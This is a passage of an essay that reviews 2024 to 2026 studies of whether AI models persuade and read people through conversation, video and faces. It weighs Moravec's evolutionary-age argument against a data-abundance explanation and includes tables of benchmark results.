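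Human persuaders in such experiments may not try very hard. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes an experiment that paid them for success. Quiz takers, who earned money for correct answers, chose between two answers while a persuader in a chat argued for one of them, picked at random. They chose the persuader's answer 67.5 percent of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9 percent of the time when it was a person. People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent right. Accuracy fell to 55 percent when Claude argued for wrong answers and to 62 percent when human persuaders did. DeepSeek-V3, which the same study tested later, had no reliable advantage over human persuaders overall, though it too was better than they were at misleading quiz takers.

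Earlier studies comparing models with human persuaders disagreed, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributed much of the disagreement to differences in context. This research had rarely included the best human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The other persuaders included randomly chosen online workers and the best performers from a persuasion tournament that started with 1,154 people. After each conversation, a British participant rated a policy from 0 to 100. The table gives effects in points on that scale, relative to a chat about an unrelated topic.

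| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching made them wordier but not reliably more persuasive. None of the 275 individual persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

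People may change a rating on a screen more readily than they act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In a donation experiment that followed the debating contest, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. These actions had consequences outside the laboratory, but the petition signers were paid survey participants, so the petition results don't show whether people would choose to spend seven minutes with a campaign's chatbot.

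### Reading the listener or supplying facts

A model could win these contests by judging what would persuade a particular listener, or by presenting more and better arguments than a person can. Only the first would be evidence that it can read people. The largest study so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Its results favour the second explanation.

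Some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and others had also been trained on personal data. Personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average, and less than one point whichever method was used. Telling models to supply facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with a simple instruction to be persuasive. Deep canvassing, in which a campaigner draws out the voter's own experience and listens without judging, is the strategy that depends most on attention to the listener. It was among the least effective and did worse than the simple instruction.

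Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion between the study's conditions, and for 75 percent among models trained by commercial developers. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it became more persuasive even though the share of its claims that checkers rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. But a model told to fabricate evidence persuaded no better than one told to use real evidence.

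This evidence is partly correlational, and prompts that produce more facts might also change the tone. Hackenburg and colleagues tested quantity experimentally in the contest with the debaters. The debaters had averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited a version of the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. It still tied with some of the best debaters in the world at equal length, so quantity can't fully explain its skill. Choosing strong arguments on a familiar issue would be enough to explain the tie, and a debater can do that without knowing much about the listener.

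*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which the median conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot and 68 from the participant, so participants gave the models little information to work with.

In the 2025 study, talking with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model. This suggests that answering a person's actual objections, a modest form of attention to the listener, helps to persuade them. But a conversation also has room for many more facts than 200 words, so the difference is an upper limit on what that attention contributed.

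Supplying facts also explains only how models change opinions, not how they get people to act. In the petition experiments, the conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Instructing the model to supply information about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. The best strategy let the model mix all the others freely and raised signing by 24 points. That was only 2.5 points more than the runner-up, which had people plan when and how they would act. If the model had been good at fitting its approach to the person, the freedom to choose should have helped more. Most of the effect on signing came from people who already supported the cause, so the models were often getting people to do something they half intended to do anyway.

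Moravec expected machines to manipulate people only once they could simulate a human brain in detail. The persuasion experiments show how that forecast could fail even if reading people is as hard as he thought, because much persuasion doesn't depend on it. For the same reason, a model's success at persuasion is only weak evidence of how well it reads people.

### Finding out before speaking

In a better test, facts would help only if they were the right ones for the listener. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, a game called MindGames. A persuader has to get a target to choose one of three proposals, for instance on AI policy. Each proposal can raise or lower the speed of development, safety and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target knows only five. The persuader may withhold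 facts but may not lie.

The target is a simple program. It adds a point to a proposal for each effect it likes, takes one away for each it dislikes, and keeps its first choice if there is a tie. It answers questions about what it knows and wants but volunteers nothing. Suppose that it likes speed, safety and trust, and that the persuader wants it to choose A. A simplified game might go like this:

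| What the target has heard | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A raises speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also, C lowers safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also, B raises speed and trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader wins by stating two facts and then stopping. Praising A is not enough, and telling the target everything makes it choose B. If the target had disliked speed, the very first fact would have counted against A. A persuader who can't see the target's knowledge and preferences should therefore:

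1. ask what the target knows about the proposals;
2. ask which effects it likes and dislikes;
3. work out which missing facts would put A ahead;
4. state those facts and leave out the rest.

In an easier version, the screen shows the target's knowledge and preferences, so players don't need the first two steps. The 124 human players won 29 percent of the harder games and 22 percent of the easier ones, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78 percent of the easier games but did not reliably beat chance in the harder ones. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), Moore, Cooper and colleagues repeated the test with a later model, o3, which won 65 percent of the easier games and 6 percent of the harder ones. A persuader who stated facts at random would win at most about 7.5 percent of games.

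In transcripts of the harder games, o3 asked an average of 4.7 questions and stated 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 questions and stated 2.5. So o3 asked questions, but then told the target too much. Its score in the easier games shows that it could pick the right facts when it was given all the information it needed. In the harder games, it had trouble collecting that information, or using it when it was scattered through a conversation.

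Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 associates signs of mental states with behaviour but lacks a model of how beliefs and desires cause choices. Their result fits that explanation, but they acknowledge that it also fits more ordinary ones. The target never volunteers anything and answers small talk with a stock sentence, which is unusual in the human dialogue the model was trained on. People also scored low, and some never won a game. The stronger models of late 2026 may do better than o3, which dates from April 2025.

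The second and third experiments replaced the program with human targets, who played the part with assigned preferences in the second and followed their own in the third. In the harder version of the game, o3 now won 51 and 43 percent of the time, respectively, and human persuaders won 34 and 37 percent, which is not a reliable difference. In the easier version, o3 clearly won more often than people did. Yet it asked only 0.4 questions per game in the harder games of the second experiment.

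Moore and colleagues worked out what the original program would have chosen given the same facts. In the second experiment's harder games, o3 and the human persuaders would each have persuaded it 2 percent of the time. The human targets never made a worse choice for themselves than the program would have, but they were cooperative. They could mention what they cared about without being asked, and they could go along with the persuader when two proposals suited them equally well. People who could plan around a program that didn't cooperate apparently didn't bother when their partner made planning unnecessary, so effective persuasion isn't good evidence of social reading in humans either.

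The experiments with human targets provide weaker evidence than the one with the program. Moore and colleagues excluded 182 of 413 games from the second experiment and 224 of 422 from the third because the targets' first choices did not fit their preferences. The most striking score, o3's 94 percent in the easier version of the third experiment, comes from only 18 games.

### Changing beliefs without talking

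Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether models can influence beliefs without talking. The model is given beliefs that characters should end up with, and has to produce them by moving people and objects between rooms. Suppose Liam should believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. The model can send Liam into the kitchen to see the machine, send him out, and then move the machine to the lobby. This is Anne's role in the Sally-Anne story, except that the model is trying to mislead. A harder goal might specify what Ava thinks Liam believes, so the model also has to control what Ava sees Liam see.

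Of the 600 tasks, 440 involved at least one false belief. GPT-5 completed about 80 percent of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 48 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 34 percent. The 40 human participants, who had passed two simple practice tasks and worked by dragging objects on a screen, scored between Claude and GPT-5. Slater and colleagues also turned every task into a story with questions. Claude answered all the questions correctly for 81 percent of the stories, a much higher share than it completed by acting. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, so it showed almost no gap, at least in this small world, between knowing what someone believes and using that knowledge.

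GPT-5's success rate varied more than people's did across settings such as a hospital, a hotel and a military base, although the underlying problems were the same. This suggests that it relied partly on associations with the words. Most models, like people, were also worse at creating false beliefs than true ones, presumably because creating a false belief requires hiding something.

GPT-5's success on Slater's task conflicts less than it seems to with o3's failure at the harder version of MindGames. Slater's characters go where the model sends them and learn only what it lets them see, so the model never has to find out what they know, and their wishes don't matter. The easier version of MindGames is similar, and o3 also played that better than people. Part of the difference may be that GPT-5 is a newer model, and running it on the harder version of MindGames would show how much.

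### Meeting the same person again

Almost all of this evidence comes from encounters of a few minutes between strangers. Moravec was thinking of tribes, whose members have to keep living together. A persuader who will meet someone again has to consider how each attempt affects that person's trust.

The quiz experiment gives limited evidence on this, because each quiz taker dealt with the same persuader for ten questions. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point of that lead per question, so it was about four points ahead by the tenth. The human persuaders' success did not change. Claude's decline came almost entirely from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. After a quiz taker had confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments, agreement with Claude dropped from 73 to 61 percent, but the same experience with a human persuader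 made no noticeable difference.

Liu and colleagues suspect that quiz takers learned to discount a persuader who had proved unreliable. Claude's style may have made this easier. It wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for people, and used more words that express total certainty, such as "completely". Such language was associated with greater success overall, but a confident claim that turns out to be wrong probably reduces trust more than a casual one does. Claude also repeated its rhetorical devices more than people did, which may have made them easier to recognise as tactics. Because the software decided when each persuader had to mislead, the experiment can't show whether Claude would have protected its reputation if free to choose.

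### Whether the weak skills are old

The evolutionary-age argument predicts that models will be weak at the older skills. Keeping track of what others have seen is an old skill, and GPT-5 did it better than the human participants when the scene was in writing. Asking people what they know and want can't be older than language, yet o3 did badly at the whole task of asking and then choosing what to say. The argument therefore gets the order of these two skills backwards. o3 said too much even after it received truthful answers to its questions. A defender could reply that the questions in MindGames only replace an older ability to sense what others want without asking, but lacking that ability can't explain this mistake.

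The data-abundance hypothesis fits better, though not perfectly. Speeches, editorials and forum arguments record a great deal of what persuaders said. They rarely record someone deciding that she doesn't yet know enough to make her case, or holding back a good argument because it would have backfired on that listener. Training text therefore contains far more examples of presenting facts than of deliberately leaving them out. Post-training may add to the problem, since raters who judge one reply at a time will often prefer a full answer over a question in return. These experiments tested neither explanation. Scarcity of text also can't be the only cause, because interviews and sales manuals do contain advice on asking first.

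Long relationships are a less useful test because both theories predict that models should have difficulty with them. Managing trust among familiar companions is presumably a very old skill, and few texts record a relationship from beginning to end.

MindGames could be used to test whether models fail for lack of data or because of a deeper inability. At the end of each game, the target has either chosen the persuader's proposal or not, so success can be checked. A developer could therefore train a model by rewarding it for winning over many thousands of games, without showing it any human examples. If the model learned to ask questions first and then say only what helps, and kept doing so in unfamiliar games, its earlier failure would have had little to do with how long the skill took to evolve in people.

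## Reading people from faces, voices and live scenes

In nearly all the experiments so far, someone had already put the evidence into words. In the NOVA interview, Moravec said he expected his robots to judge moods without that help, from "a modest observation of body language". He agreed with the interviewer that the MIT Media Lab was already doing some mood recognition in 1997. In late 2026, leading models still misread many short clips that people understand at a glance, although people also do badly on some tests of this kind.

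### Watching a clip and reading its caption

*Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) compared 348 image models, 8 video models and more than 20 language models with human judgements of 250 three-second clips of people doing everyday things. At least ten people rated each clip on features such as how directly the people in it faced each other, whether they were communicating, and how pleasant or intense the scene was. The image and video models processed the clips, while the language models got only one-sentence captions, at least five per clip, written by other people who had watched the clips.

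For each model, the researchers took the numbers it computed internally for every clip or caption. They used 200 of the clips to fit a formula that predicted ratings from those numbers, then tested it on the other 50. A correlation of 1 between predicted and actual ratings would be perfect. The table compares the language model and the vision model that ranked highest overall. The vision model is a version of OpenAI's CLIP, which processes still frames.

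| What people rated | Language model with captions | CLIP with frames |
|---|---|---|
| How directly people face each other | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Whether they are communicating | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Whether they are acting together | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| How pleasant the scene is | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| How intense it is | 0.68 | 0.39 |

No video model ranked in the top thirty. On average, language models clearly beat video models at predicting whether people were acting together and how intense the scene was. The differences on communication and pleasantness could be due to chance.

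The language models had a large advantage because a person had watched and described each clip for them. Garcia and colleagues had also asked for descriptions of "actions and interactions", so a caption might contain the word "talking", which reveals that people are communicating. Shuffling the words in the captions did not reliably change most of the predictions, which suggests that the language models relied mainly on vocabulary. The vision models apparently lacked the step from the moving picture to the right few words. Brain scans of people watching the clips support this reading. Language models best predicted what people concluded, but they were not the best predictors of activity in any of the brain areas studied.

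### Current models on pictures and video

Multimodal models accept pictures and often video, so they can write the caption themselves. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave 25 of these models 522 questions about images and clips, such as why a person in a video stops running after a bus. People answered 93.1 percent correctly. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 percent at its highest reasoning setting. It scored 6.6 percent when the researchers removed the pictures, so it could not have got far by guessing from the wording.

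Social questions were the weakest category for 21 of the 25 models. They were also slightly harder for people, however:

| Kind of question | People | GPT-6 Astra | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened before, or will happen next | 97.0% | 58.2% | 38.8 |
| Space and physical objects | 94.9% | 53.6% | 41.3 |
| People's intentions, roles and relationships | 89.1% | 46.1% | 43.0 |
| Patterns and unstated context | 89.2% | 55.6% | 33.6 |

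GPT-6 Astra therefore trailed people by only slightly more on social questions than on questions such as whether a car would fit between two others. The 25 models scored on average about ten points lower on social questions than on the rest, and people scored about five points lower, so part of the models' drop may be because the social questions are harder. The human scores are also high partly because Guo and colleagues kept only the 15 percent of draft questions that passed three rounds of review, and dropped any on which people disagreed. The gap can also narrow from one model version to the next. GPT-6 Sol scored 22.4 percent on the social questions, and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 36.4 percent.

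Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53 percent, the model had misread something visible, such as who was who or which way someone was facing. In 41 percent, it had failed to infer something the picture did not show, such as a motive. It had reasoned badly from the right facts in only 5 percent.

Models make the same kind of mistake when no people are involved. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. That figure depends on the mix of questions,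 and they built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. But *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

Extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbols, probably because a model reasons mostly in words. If it missed the steam rising from a mug when it processed the picture, reasoning for longer will not recover that detail. The same would apply to a clenched jaw when the model is reading a face.

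Sometimes a model has the visual information but does not use it. In *Can Agents Read the Room?*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models play characters in 240 scenes based on the sitcom *Friends*. In one scene, Chandler says he is fine, but his face and posture suggest otherwise, and Monica should respond to that. The models either worked from pictures of the characters alone or first described the visible expressions in words. Their average score for adjusting to the other characters was 31.2 out of 100 with pictures alone and 49.6 when they wrote the description first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 34.1 and 71.8.

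Each model wrote its own description, so it must have got useful information from the pictures. Putting that information into words helped the model use it when deciding what to say, much as reminding a model what Mary knew about the mouldy crisps helped it predict what she would do. The size of the effect is less certain because language models did the scoring and an image generator drew the faces, which may have been easier to describe than real ones.

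### Whether a face shows a feeling

So far the tests have treated human judgement as the right answer. In a 2019 review, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued that facial movements are a poor guide to emotion. People may scowl when they are angry or when they are concentrating, and angry people often don't scowl. An expression's meaning depends on the person, the culture and the situation. If so, a model that labels faces as observers do may only be repeating the observers' mistakes.

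*Social Signal Bench* (Ravi, Bargum and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how large this problem is. Most of the researchers work at Interhuman AI, a company that builds such systems. At least three trained raters marked ten signals, including hesitation, stress and frustration, in video of real conversations. The raters often disagreed. On a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.25 for stress and 0.19 for interest.

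To allow for this, the researchers weighted each signal by how many raters had marked it and how confident they were, and gave partial credit for near misses. A model's score is

2S ÷ (N + W),

where S is the credit it earns, W is the total weight of the signals the raters marked, and N is the weight of the model's own answers, with each unmatched answer counting as 1. Suppose the raters marked uncertainty with weight 0.9 and hesitation with weight 0.6. A model that answers "confusion" and "hesitation" gets 0.66 of the credit for uncertainty, because confusion is closely related to it. S is then 0.9 × 0.66 + 0.6 = 1.194, N and W are both 1.5, and the score is 0.80. Answering only "hesitation" would score 0.57.

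Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the best score of any general-purpose model on the video clips, at 40.9 (scores are multiplied by 100). Five trained people averaged 38.9 on a subset of the same clips. Both scores are low, so their similarity is not clear evidence of human-level social reading. On clips where the original raters had marked nothing, the five people reported at least one signal more than half the time. The original raters had followed the whole conversation, while the models and the five people saw only isolated clips. The best models therefore disagree with the original raters about as much as a trained person does, and nobody knows how often those raters were right about what the speaker felt.

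Barrett's objection also weakens Moravec's premise that social interaction is one of the things people do best. If people are often wrong about the feelings of strangers, machines have a lower standard to meet than he supposed.

### Friends, strangers and timing

*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of the unreliable panel by asking models and people a question with a factual answer, whether two people in a clip already knew each other. It used 20-second clips of 96 pairs, half of which had just met, so guessing would score 50 percent. Every pair was playing the same game, discussing questions such as whether it would be better to fly or be invisible, so the topic did not reveal the answer.

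| What the judge received | Average person | Majority vote of people | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Sound | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% |

None of the differences between the best model and the majority vote is statistically reliable. The best models therefore did well, since it is fairer to compare one model with one person judging alone than with a majority vote. But they were exceptions, as only three of the 26 entries reliably beat guessing, all of them versions of Google's Gemini. The best model on sound also strongly favoured the answer "strangers". It recognised 94 percent of the strangers but only 40 percent of the pairs who knew each other, whereas people were about equally good at both.

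People did better when they could see the pair as well as hear them. The top score among the models stayed the same, and the model that had done best on sound alone fell to 57.3 percent with video. With only 96 clips, the test could have missed a small benefit from video, but the result fits the weakness in vision that Guo and colleagues found.

The transcript scores matter for the data-abundance hypothesis. Neither people nor models could reliably identify acquaintances from the words alone, so transcripts of this kind of conversation leave out nearly everything a learner would need, including timing. Girard and colleagues cite a finding by Emma Templeton and others that people who feel connected reply to each other faster, and that outsiders can hear the difference. Friends also tend to laugh together or immediately after each other.

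Judging timing in a recording is easier than getting it right in a live conversation. People usually begin to answer almost as soon as the other person stops, so they must predict the end of a sentence from its grammar and melody. A voice program that waits for silence will interrupt someone who pauses to think, and if it waits longer, it will seem slow or reluctant. FriendBench does not test live timing, because its models only listen. Poor timing may be one reason voice systems did badly in the spoken Turing test, but the overall score does not distinguish its effect from that of an unnatural voice or odd wording.

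### Separating age from missing data

The evolutionary-age argument predicts that machines will be slow to learn to read live scenes, because reading faces is a very old skill. The data-abundance hypothesis predicts the same delay, because few recordings are labeled with what the people in them felt or intended. The weakness of current models at this task therefore doesn't favor one explanation over the other.

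Video is plentiful. V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta, trained on about a million hours of it. But while a language model has to predict how people reply to one another, a video model learns by predicting missing parts of a scene, which mostly means predicting how bodies, objects and the camera move. It can do that well without learning which differences between two scenes matter to people.

Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, tested the effect of giving a video model that missing information. They showed 245 people three clips at a time and asked which was the odd one out, collecting 49,484 judgements of the same 250 clips. They trained video models on the judgements about 200 clips, changing less than 2 percent of the parameters, and tested them on the other 50. Because people differed, no model could explain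 more than about 21 percent of the variation in these judgements. V-JEPA 2 explained 8.6 percent before this training and 17.2 percent after. The best language model with captions explained 13.4 percent.

The benefit of the training seems to extend beyond the original task. After training, a newer, smaller version of V-JEPA 2 also classified interactions between moving geometric shapes with 81 percent accuracy, up from 55 percent and close to the rate at which people agree with each other. When Garcia and Isik trained it on similarities between captions instead of on human judgements, it improved less on the original task, so the benefit didn't come only from language.

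Ravi and colleagues found a similar jump. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a fairly small open model, scored 20.5 on their video test before training and 44.0 after training on about 20 hours of labelled conversation, beating every general-purpose model they tried. But another model, trained on a larger private collection, labelled nearly half of those hours, so more human labelling went into the result than the 20-hour figure indicates.

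These results count against the view that an engineer must rebuild ancient machinery before a program can read a scene. They don't fit the simplest form of the data-abundance hypothesis either, since a million hours of video helped V-JEPA 2 less than captions helped a language model, and a modest number of human judgements then made up the difference. The kind of data apparently matters more than the amount. Useful structure may also replace some data. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) argues for giving models simple information about the position of bodies in space, and Garcia and colleagues likewise recommended models that explicitly track people, objects and the relations between them.

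Practice on a task nearly always raises a model's score, however old the skill, so a jump after training cannot show whether the evolutionary-age argument is right. Failures on recent skills are also hard to interpret. One question in Humanity's First Exam asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and several models get it wrong. Reading is a recent skill, but a defender of the argument could say that finding a letter and seeing its colour depend on much older abilities.

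A fairer test would train one video model on two skills that people have rarely labelled on video, one ancient, such as recognizing fear, and one recent, such as understanding a referee's signals. Both rely on vision, which is ancient, so vision alone could not explain a difference between them. Researchers would count how many labelled clips the model needed for each skill before its answers matched people's as well as people's answers match each other's. The evolutionary-age argument predicts that fear will take many more clips. The data-abundance hypothesis predicts roughly equal numbers, provided that frightened people and referees were about equally common in the model's earlier training video.

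## Evolutionary age, data and checkable feedback as predictors

Social skill is a poor test of whether evolutionary age or data better predicts what machines learn early, because people write down most of its younger parts, so the two predictors mostly agree. The predictions differ more clearly for other skills. Object recognition is ancient, but people have put billions of photographs online. Research mathematics is recent, but mathematicians publish finished proofs and seldom record their failed attempts.

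### Age and selection pressure together

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that a skill's age can't fully explain how hard it is for machines, since basic communication is old, yet computers pass information to one another far faster than people do. In his revised account, the brain is hard to match at a skill only if natural selection has had time to improve it and being better at it gave an advantage. Even in a laboratory, a trait as valuable to bacteria as antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to become common. Communicating well gives an animal little advantage when the rest of its species communicates badly. Vision and movement meet both conditions, but abstract reasoning is too recent to meet the first.

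The other half of Erdil's account is that more data can make up for a worse way of learning. A program that needs a thousand times as many examples as a person to learn something will still match people wherever developers can supply that many. Language models train on at least 300,000 times as many words as a 12-year-old has encountered, so they could be extremely inefficient learners and still write well.

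This account fits the social results better than Moravec's version did, but partly because it is flexible. If survival depended on judging the tribe's intentions, selection for that skill was strong and machines should find it hard. The account can then attribute a model's success in text to abundant data and its failure on video to selection. Testing it would require independent measures of both data and selection, and nobody has measured how much selection a human skill has faced.

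### What fits in a genome

Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode "a billion years of experience". A calculation in Erdil's essay limits how literally one can take this. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, and storing the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can hold two bits, so its capacity is about 750 megabytes. Erdil gives 400 megabytes, which seems too low, but on either figure storing the synapse strengths would take more than 100,000 times the genome's capacity. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the mismatch at a factor of a million or more.

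In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) infers that evolution produced the brain's design and a method of learning, but did not set the brain's connections the way training sets a model's parameters. Each person acquires most of the connection strengths through experience. Erdil estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. A 30-year-old has lived about a billion seconds, so growing up takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. By his account, the largest AI training runs passed 10²⁴ operations around 2023. Since those systems also get far more data than a person does, any advantage the brain keeps must come from better methods of learning.

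Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, starts from the same mismatch but draws almost the opposite lesson. A colt walks within hours of birth and a spider is born ready to hunt, before either has had time to learn much from experience. Young deer mice dig the burrow typical of their species even when mothers of another species raise them. Zador argues that the genome holds compressed rules for wiring the brain, and that most animal behaviour comes from those rules. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes an artificial version, in which a small network generates the connections of a much larger one.

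Inborn rules and learning can also work together, as they do in face perception. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, but they still have to learn to tell individuals apart.

On either view, an engineer doesn't have to copy a billion years of experience, because each new animal inherits less than a gigabyte of it. That weakens Moravec's reasoning about the size of the old machinery. The old skills could still be hard to reproduce, because a short set of instructions can be very hard to find. Erdil puts the upper limit on the computation evolution could have used to find them at 10⁴⁵ operations, at least 10¹⁵ times as many as he thinks people have used on AI.

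### Forecasts from the revised account

Erdil proposes the gap between the best people and the median person, after equal training, as a rough proxy for past selection on a skill. Skills that selection has worked on heavily should vary little between people, so machines should take longer to match people where the gap is narrow, as in muscle control, than where it is wide, as in mathematical research. In mathematical research, he thinks genetic differences alone could make one person ten times as productive as another.

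The proxy depends on how the skill is measured. In the debating contest, elite debaters shifted opinions less than twice as far as random online workers. That gap looks narrow, which would suggest that machines learn persuasion late, yet the AI beat both groups. But the gap may not be narrow, because nobody knows what ratio on an opinion scale corresponds to a tenfold difference in mathematics.

In December 2024, Erdil predicted that AI would take over four kinds of work relatively early: the reasoning parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely. He expected AI to take longer to replace car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

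Software engineering has gone as he expected, and research is following. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions that month. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Mathematics has changed even more than research, while people still do the work of plumbers and surgeons. There is less evidence on management, and it is older. In 2025 Anthropic let an AI run a small online business, with mediocre but promising results.

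These successes don't show that the evolutionary part of the account was needed. Coding is recent, but programmers have also published enormous amounts of code, and programs can be tested automatically. Mathematics is more informative, because Erdil named a shortage of good data as the only obstacle there. He expected developers to overcome this by paying people to produce more data or by having models generate it.

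Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned Erdil's reasoning into scores for more than 19,000 work tasks. Three AI models rated each task from 0 to 2 on four factors: how much human performance varies, how much data exists, how much of the skill people can't put into words, and how far the brain's way of learning surpasses a machine's. Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. The scores correlate at 0.72 with an earlier index of exposure to language models and negatively with Frey and Osborne's 2013 index, so they partly reverse that older forecast. But Schaal compared the scores with other forecasts, not with work that machines had taken over. The scores also agree well with Erdil's list, which is to be expected because the factors came from Erdil.

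### Whether there is a pattern to explain

Arvind Narayanan doubts that there is a pattern to explain. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he says that a proper test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for machines, and plot one rating against the other. Nobody has done this. Researchers discuss the tasks that interest them, which are mostly hard for people or for machines but not for both. They leave out tasks like measuring the brightness of a picture, which is easy for both, and predicting hit songs, which is hard for both.

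Selection of this kind can create a strong correlation between unrelated variables. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, so that the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. If researchers ignore 20 of the tasks that are easy for both and 20 of those that are hard for both, 60 tasks remain. Of these, 50 are easy for one and hard for the other, and the correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is −0.67.

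The objection is strong against the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. It applies equally to the data-abundance hypothesis, whose supporters also cite the cases they remember. It matters less for claims about the order in which machines acquired particular skills. Machines played championship chess long before they could reliably pick up the pieces, and that order would still need explaining if many dull tasks were added to the list.

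Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec solved narrow puzzles with fixed rules but failed outside them, where reasoning depends on common sense. He suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities beneath it.

Some of his remarks are now out of date. He wrote in January 2026 that AI reasoning good enough to replace human expertise in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved", and that much of his work rests on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. Later that year, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. He may still be right about law, and one of his explanations has held up well. A program can play millions of games of chess and find out at once which ones it won, and mathematics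 turns out to allow similar checking, but nothing can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately.

### Four kinds of skill

The table sorts skills by age and data to show where the two accounts differ. A recent skill is one no older than language, and data means recorded human performance that a program can learn from.

| | Much data | Little data |
|---|---|---|
| **Old skill** | Recognising objects in photographs | Dexterous manipulation, reading live scenes |
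| **Recent skill** | Transcribing speech, coding | Research mathematics |

Both accounts expect machines to learn coding early and dexterity late, so those cases can't separate them. Object recognition and research mathematics can.

The history of object recognition favours data as a predictor. Vision was once a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines, and Narayanan notes that people stopped using it after about 2012, when performance jumped. The main ideas behind the jump dated from the 1980s, but researchers now had enough labelled photographs, and chips fast enough to train models on them. Evolutionary age may still explain part of the delay, since Erdil points out that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but couldn't outline the cats in a photograph as well as people do until the 2010s. Leading models also still make visual mistakes that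 people rarely make, as the tests with coffee mugs and neon signs showed.

The successful vision programs relied on their design as well as on data. Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, points out that they applied the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, a design that goes back to studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. In this case the skill's long evolution helped engineers, because it had produced a good solution for biologists to find and engineers to borrow.

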